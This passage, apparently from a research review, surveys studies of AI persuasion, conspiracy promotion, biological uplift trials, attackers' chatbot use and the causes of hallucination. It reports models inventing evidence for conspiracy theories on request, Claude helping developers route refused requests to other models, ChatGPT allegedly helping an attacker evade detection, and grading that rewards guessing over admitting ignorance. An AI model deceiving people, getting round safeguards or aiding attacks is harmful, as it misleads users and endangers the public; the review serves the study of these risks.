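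| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points and contained 22 claims each, about 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The selected conversations therefore had six or seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation.

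The trade-off doesn't prove that falsehoods persuade better than facts. A model made to produce more claims may run out of facts it can reproduce reliably and hallucinate the rest. The falsehoods would then be a by-product of the method that makes the model persuasive. The last row of the table supports this reading, because telling the model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But this is a weak test, since the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for the total number of claims and found no sign that more false ones made the model more persuasive.

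Falsehoods that persuade only as well as facts are still useful to a propagandist, who can use a model to argue for a position that few facts support.

### Conspiracy theories

Most political positions have some good arguments behind them, so a stricter test is whether a model can convince people of something that is almost certainly false. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that conversations with a model can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether such conversations can also increase that belief.

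Researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, then talked with a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, so its trained refusals made almost no difference.

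One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o presented invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and confidence fell to 10%. Across the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by an average of 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, followed an admission that the model had misled the participant, and rebutted each false claim individually, whereas people who read a fake news site get no such admission or correction.

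In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. When it did argue in favour, it had 64% of the original effect, mostly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context.

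This is better evidence that false claims help persuade people than anything in the political experiments. The number of relevant claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, so a shortage of claims can't explain the drop. Political positions and conspiracy theories may differ in how much they depend on false claims. Someone arguing for a tax rise can replace a false claim with an equally good true one, while someone arguing that the moon landing was faked usually can't. Even so, true claims alone moved people some way towards a false conclusion, and a fact-checker who examines claims one by one would miss this.

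The fourth experiment gave four models, then among the most advanced, permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. The share of their claims that were false rose in the same order, from 41% to 82% and 89%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the one with the lowest share of false claims was no less persuasive than the others. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, although that doesn't help with models whose safeguards someone has removed.

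Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points, which could be chance, after a model argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. The experiment measured only stated intentions, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

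### Comparison with skilled people

Propagandists could already hire people to argue for them, so it matters whether models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters.

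The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to a similar length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Most online comments are closer to 54 words than to 294. The cost estimates suggest that an influence operation saves money by using a model to write such comments, but the model probably doesn't persuade better than the hired writers it replaces.

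The people being persuaded were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In a follow-up survey, which most participants answered about ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation a year before an election would thus achieve very little, although the remaining 1.9 points make it hard to argue that people had just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

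### The case that the fears are exaggerated

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that generative AI would not change much, because demand limits the consumption of misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already abundant, free and cheap to produce, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them. These users already had all the false stories they could want, and they don't have more time to read the additional ones a model can write. LKM's fake newsrooms drew hardly any engagement, which fits this argument well.

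Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that better writing would matter. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, they estimated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more influence overall. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable stories for every false one. If models made the false stories 50% more persuasive, a 1% gain for the reliable stories would offset it. But this calculation treats all stories as interchangeable, and accurate reports about football and the weather don't correct a false report about a polling station. It also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to the small group that reads most of the misinformation.

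Later experiments supported their view on personalisation. They set aside the possibility that chatbots might pose as real people, build relationships with individuals and then feed them misinformation, because they considered it entirely speculative. The use of Claude to impersonate an Iranian activist has since come close to this. They also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effects might be worse elsewhere.

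Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the disaster predicted for the 2024 elections had not happened. In their view, politicians' own willingness to lie had mattered far more than AI. They also pointed out that ordinary campaigning persuades few people. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

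Simon and Altay add that people are good at spotting false news and tend to be too sceptical of true news, as the tweet study also found. This need not contradict the finding that people can't tell when a chatbot makes things up, because the tasks are quite different. Someone judging a headline can take their time over a single claim, while someone talking with a model has to deal with dozens and keep up their side of the discussion.

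Sceptics now mostly accept the laboratory results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, grants that models have become very good at persuasion but thinks turning this into real-world influence may be harder. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, comes to a similar view. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, takes the 2025 experiments more seriously and thinks they show an extensive threat of misinformation. The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about whether people will ever have such conversations with models outside the laboratory.

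### Persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with most of the features of ChatGPT and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

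Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. In a hypothetical referendum, the covert arguments would shift about 1% of votes, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would shift about 21%.

Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Adjusting for these people doubles the effect to 0.09 points, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income compared with 212, and many of them came weeks before the final survey. Among participants whose conversations offered a chance to bring up basic income within a day of the survey, the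 estimated effect was about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison isn't properly randomised, however.

People in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

The experiment is the best evidence so far for the sceptics, but it covers only one issue and one kind of persuader. Velez and colleagues tested a company that steers its own users, not an outsider who spreads false stories. They deliberately restrained the chatbot, and the participants knew they were in a study. But they also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they expect even smaller effects in a prominent election.

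### Effects on elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments closest to a real vote, reported in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. During the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do, and according to a summary of the paper, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the same would happen in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The researchers also measured stated preferences and intentions, not votes.

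No one has measured an effect of machine-written falsehoods on the outcome of a real election. Two weeks after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was persuading people outside experiments and found none. If models could shift votes as easily as they shift survey answers, campaigns would have strong reason to use them on a huge scale, and somebody would probably have noticed the results.

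Even a small effect could decide a very close election. Suppose a fifth of voters used a chatbot that covertly supported one candidate, and 1% of them changed their vote. That would be 0.2% of all votes, or 10,000 in an election with five million voters. Nobody could see the effect in the results, because the election can't be run again without the chatbot. Velez and colleagues also say that effects as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

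Much depends on how often people talk about politics with a model. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and people who raise the subject tend to have firm opinions already. But campaigns can also start the conversation. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A voter can ignore such a message as easily as an advert, but anyone who replies enters the kind of exchange in which the experiments found the largest effects.

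## What step-by-step guidance from a model adds for someone who means harm

Unlike a propagandist, who wants text for other people to read, someone who asks a model how to carry out an attack has to act on the answer, so it is useful only if it works in practice. Much of the necessary information is already in textbooks, journals and videos, where a determined person could find it without a model, but a model might help them use it.

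### What a model can add to a search engine

Baking a first sourdough loaf is a harmless example of a task where a model's guidance helps. A search turns up dozens of recipes with different quantities and timings, and a beginner can't tell which to trust. A model picks one method and puts the steps in order, including the obvious ones that experienced bakers forget to write down. It can adjust the steps to a small oven or a cold kitchen. If the loaf comes out flat, the beginner can describe it or send a photo and ask what went wrong.

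Help after a failure may matter more to someone who means harm than to other learners, who can usually ask a teacher, a colleague or a forum. A person planning an attack risks being reported to the police by asking any of them. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. A test launch apparently failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to find out why. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

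The value of this help depends on the quality of the model's answers. A model can pick an unsuitable method or invent a step, and a beginner would find such mistakes hard to notice.

### How to measure uplift

Researchers often express uplift as a ratio:

uplift ratio = success rate with a model and the internet / success rate with the internet alone

Suppose 2% of novices can do a task with no help, 20% can do it with the internet, and 24% can do it with the internet and a model. The success rate with the model is 12 times the rate with no help, but only 1.2 times the rate with the internet alone. A comparison with no help would make any useful source of information, such as a public library, look dangerous. Anyone who can use the model can also search the web, so the 1.2 ratio is the one that measures what the model adds.

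Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to block them for the control group, which then works with a version of the internet that most people no longer see. Comparing against this group is still the right way to judge what language models as a whole have added, but it is less suitable for judging one new model, because someone who couldn't use that model could use last year's model instead.

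A ratio also doesn't show how common success is. The ratio is 2 whether the success rate rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. If 100 people try, the first increase means one extra success and the second means 40.

### Tests on paper and on a computer

Models most clearly help people who only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, and "in silico" means done on a computer. The researchers were mostly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, which works on biological security.

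Ten participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most of them did a single longer task under one condition. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

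Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. They were about 1 to 19 without models and about 1 to 5 with them, roughly a fourfold increase. The two measures are close when success is rare and differ more when it is common. If success rose from 50% to 80%, the odds would rise fourfold but the success rate only 1.6-fold.

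On a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, novices with language models scored 28% and novices without them scored 5%. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22%. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though this wasn't quite fair to the experts because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Models made no measurable difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think the advantage disappeared because they had given both groups the published paper on which the task was based. If they are right, much of a model's contribution on other tasks is finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for the human participants, so the results of this task are weak evidence.

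On most tests, models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so uplift could grow without any improvement in the models, as people learn when to defer to them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. A few participants had found questions from that test posted online in full, which may explain some of the difference.

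Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no indication that safeguards had been hard to overcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly hindered this kind of use. But the figure is based on what participants wrote about their work, so it would include any participants who had trouble but didn't mention it.

### The first laboratory trial

A person can answer questions about an experiment correctly and still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. The participants had about three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1.

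On the first attempt, three of the five participants with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The researchers say the study was too small for statistical conclusions. They also report inconsistent figures for the internet group, with three of the five succeeding within two attempts but only one success on the first attempt and one more on the second. Experts stepped in when participants got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

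The study is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and sound, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but participants then complained that reading its long answers slowed them down.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with all AI tools blocked and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests and replies, were switched off.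 Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning their group.

Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a target result but no procedure, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

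The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%). The uplift ratio is therefore 0.79, but with so few successes, the margin of error runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models lowering the novices' chances, leaving them unchanged or raising them considerably.

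So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which was lower than Active Site had planned. Active Site had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, while experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

The model group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and multiplying, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with success rates of 80% with models and 62.5% without. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

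Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a cut of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They put the probability that models help at all at about 86%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses far more of the data.

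The model group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who never starts a task misses all its steps. In a separate analysis, the estimated probability that models helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Someone with a real project doesn't have to stop after eight weeks, so a person who has reached a late step by then may still finish.

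Other features of the trial also make its results hard to apply to a real attempt. The trial was easier in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, whereas someone making a real attempt would have to obtain equipment and materials and combine the steps. On the other hand, participants couldn't study between sessions, and 40% of those with models never sent them a picture, even though a model can often diagnose a problem from one. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

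A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, says the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The co-author also warns against treating such trials as conclusive. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as some assurance that mid-2025 models did not have a large effect.

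Even if a model's guidance helped people much more with laboratory tasks, the overall danger wouldn't rise in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A person who can do the laboratory work still has to want to cause an outbreak, get the materials and avoid being caught.

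### Bad advice or lack of skill

The novices in the trial may have lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how to handle a delicate sample, but it can't give someone the manual skill to do it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the movement. Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise write that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the primary barrier for an untrained person.

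In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, published evidence for another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went through the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of participants who had used models, concentrating on the DNA task. The first step of that task, which needs no manual skill, was to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them.

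Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials for this task. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, so the laboratory work looked like the obstacle when only 12 succeeded, but many of those 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces.

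Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked however skilled they were. If those 31 had started from a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the others, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the upper limit of the success rate at the hands-on stage, and note that nobody can know how the 31 would have done with a workable plan.

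The models contributed to the bad plans. Hong and colleagues had already found that they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Because of these errors, the model group was no more likely than the internet group to get its first requests right, though it made them sooner. This was the only one of the five tasks in which the internet group had the higher success rate, though the difference could be due to chance.

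The cell culture result is also evidence against the idea that hands-on skill was the main barrier. More than half of the novices taught themselves the task with the internet alone. Experts had expected it to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Far fewer people completed the DNA task, which depended more on choices a person can make at a desk.

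### The dispute over hands-on skill

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term covers abilities of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection.

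Those who argue that these skills are within reach cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. But degree students have teachers, working equipment and no need for secrecy. The trial is a better guide to what someone can learn alone, and it supports both sides to some extent. Most beginners were able to keep cells alive within weeks, but about 93% of those without models and 95% of those with them failed to complete all three core tasks, even in a laboratory that stocked everything they needed. Of the 29 with a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still failed it.

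Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than Jia and colleagues. They use examples of models' answers to argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial is evidence against a strong version of this claim. It began after the leading models had started to beat experts on biology tests, but novices who relied on models often ended up with the wrong parts.

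The two sides would expect different results from better models. More accurate advice will help novices only a little if manual skill is the main obstacle, but uplift should grow as the advice improves if bad advice caused a large share of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues expect it to grow, because they found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made in the trial. The older models also handled poorly written requests much worse, and novices are likely to write such requests.

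Other research also suggests that the trial's results may be out of date. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 more recent models. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened, most of them within 15 months of publication. These findings were mostly about what models do when tested alone, so they don't show how quickly the results of a trial with people go out of date. But the Active Site result depended partly on wrong advice, and findings of that kind have tended to weaken or disappear.

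Better advice alone won't complete an experiment, and only another trial can show how many more novices would finish. Automation could also reduce the skill a person needs. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare materials and fix some breakdowns, and the experiments did not involve living cells or animals. Turner notes that the laboratory's developers haven't measured how much it would help a novice.

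### Scientists who used Claude

People who already have laboratory skills might gain more from a model than novices do, because they can recognise a bad answer. This is difficult to measure because, as the METR author notes, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the research is new. In a discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one participant suggests that randomly dividing about 100 experts would be enough to even out differences in ability, but finding that many willing experts is hard.

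For now, the evidence about experts comes from company investigations. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists who used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. They reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The company withheld their names and countries and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." All five projects also had plausible medical or scientific purposes, such as understanding how a dangerous virus might emerge naturally or developing painkillers from venom.

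| Research | What Claude contributed | Response of Anthropic's biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Code for the platform through which the researchers reached AI models; later, editing of research documents | Blocked the grant application |
| How a bird virus adapts to mammals | Help with literature, study design, data analysis and writing, over thousands of messages | Blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones |
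| How a family of viruses disables immune defences | A complete grant application, from hypothesis to statistics, in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venoms with possible medical or paralysing effects | Help with a catalogue of venom components and software for optimising them | Mostly did not block it |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Help with the redesign and with quarterly progress reports, kept deliberately vague | Mostly did not block it |

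Much of this help is with writing and planning. Anthropic judged that the bird virus researcher got mainly clerical assistance, and that the weak models could not do expert-level biology. In the first case, Claude didn't help with the grant application, but it did help the platform's developers redirect requests it would have refused to answer, sending them to other companies' models. It did so because the developers had described the code as a fix for excessive refusals. The third case involved Claude Opus 5, the most capable of the models mentioned. A scientist might need weeks to write a full grant application, so finishing one in an hour saves a lot of time, but the application alone isn't enough to produce a virus.

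Anthropic estimates uplift here by reading the conversations and judging what the model added. It had no comparison group, and nobody knows how far these scientists would have got with a colleague or another model. A success rate may also fail to reflect the benefit to an expert who saves a month on planning but would have succeeded anyway.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers doing dual-use work keep finding ways to use its models, not as evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that advanced biological abilities should be available only to users it has vetted. The cases support that conclusion, but the company chose which ones to publish.

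### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

In 2025 and 2026, police and lawyers reported several attacks in which the attacker had consulted ChatGPT. So many people now use chatbots that some attackers will too, just as they use maps and search engines. The chatbot's contribution is what matters, but the records show what people asked much more clearly than what difference the answers made.

In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, according to police, the soldier used ChatGPT and other generative AI to help plan the attack. GigaLaw's *Man in Cybertruck Explosion Used ChatGPT to Plan Attack, Police Say* reports that the soldier's searches concerned explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The searches don't show that any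 answer changed the attack, and a search engine could have quickly answered the question about fireworks.

The records are more complete for the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the evidence against the accused student includes more than 200 AI messages. *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (WKMG ClickOrlando, 2026) describes transcripts in which the student complained about a failed attempt to date someone and ChatGPT offered consolation. The student then asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

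State authorities say ChatGPT also gave the student information about weapons and ammunition, and about when and where to find the most people, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026). The widow of one of the victims is suing OpenAI. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave only publicly available information, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*.

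OpenAI in effect claims that there was no uplift, and for single facts it may well be right. A student can see when a campus is busy without asking a model. But the biology studies suggest that a model also helps by choosing and arranging public information, which OpenAI's reply doesn't address. The transcripts can't settle whether there was uplift, because they don't show what the student would have done with only a search engine. A shooting also requires far less technical knowledge than laboratory work, so a model has less to add.

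The longest known exchange preceded the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. The Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (2026) describes a court filing that covers more than a year of conversations, some of them about fantasies of mass violence. An amended lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker make a weapon part and wrote elaborate scenarios of mass shootings, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that the filing also quotes chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT helped the attacker avoid detection. These claims come from plaintiffs suing OpenAI. The plaintiffs chose which messages to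 quote, and no court has ruled on the claims yet.

If the claims are true, help with the weapon part is operational guidance of the kind uplift studies try to measure, but the scenarios are not. An earlier lawsuit, described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a counsellor, confidant and ally. On that account, it mainly provided company and encouragement, which might make someone more likely to attempt an attack without making the attempt more likely to succeed. The laboratory trials can't detect this effect, because the researchers gave every participant the same goal and paid them to pursue it.

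Police also allege that a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 had used AI in possibly planning an attack on a school. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT)'s *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) notes that the details are still secret. It is therefore unknown what the AI contributed, if anything.

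## How often answers are wrong and where the errors come from

Bad advice from models spoiled many of the novices' plans in the laboratory trial, and models make mistakes on other subjects too. These errors arise mainly when a model guesses at a fact it doesn't know or repeats false information from a web page. Better training can reduce the guessing, but it can't create reliable web pages on subjects that have none.

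### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model can learn spelling as a pattern because the same words recur throughout its training text. But a person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so the model has to have seen the date, preferably many times. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. If someone's birthday appears only in a single obituary, a model may learn what birthdays look like without learning that one, and so produce a plausible date instead.

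Kalai and colleagues prove that pre-training leads to such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their proof links writing statements to sorting them into true and false. They start with a set of statements, half true and half random errors, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must give substantial probability to false statements, so it will also write some. The share of its output that is false is at least about twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, the model can only guess, so it sorts half the statements wrongly, and nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

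They also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses a method of Alan Turing's for judging how many things remain unseen from the share that appear only once in a sample. For example, if a birdwatcher has seen a fifth of the birds on a list only once, there are probably many more species they haven't seen.

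Other errors arise because a model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes the word as four tokens rather than eight letters. DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Why later training doesn't remove the guessing

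Developers could train a model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests of models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a passable answer containing a hallucination.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 60, and on the other 40 their best guess is right 25% of the time. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70. It also gives 30 false answers, but the test doesn't deduct points for them, so the model that guesses looks better. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

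If the test takes away one point for each wrong answer, the guesser drops to 40 (70 − 30) and the other model stays at 60. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs

penalty = t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and at 90% it is 9. At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. With a penalty of 3, a model that is exactly 75% confident breaks even on average, because its expected gain is 0.75 points and its expected loss is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. It should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Some school exams have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

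This argument shows that guessing raises a model's score under the usual grading, but not how much of the guessing that grading causes. Human feedback probably contributes too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rank responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their rankings can therefore reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance.

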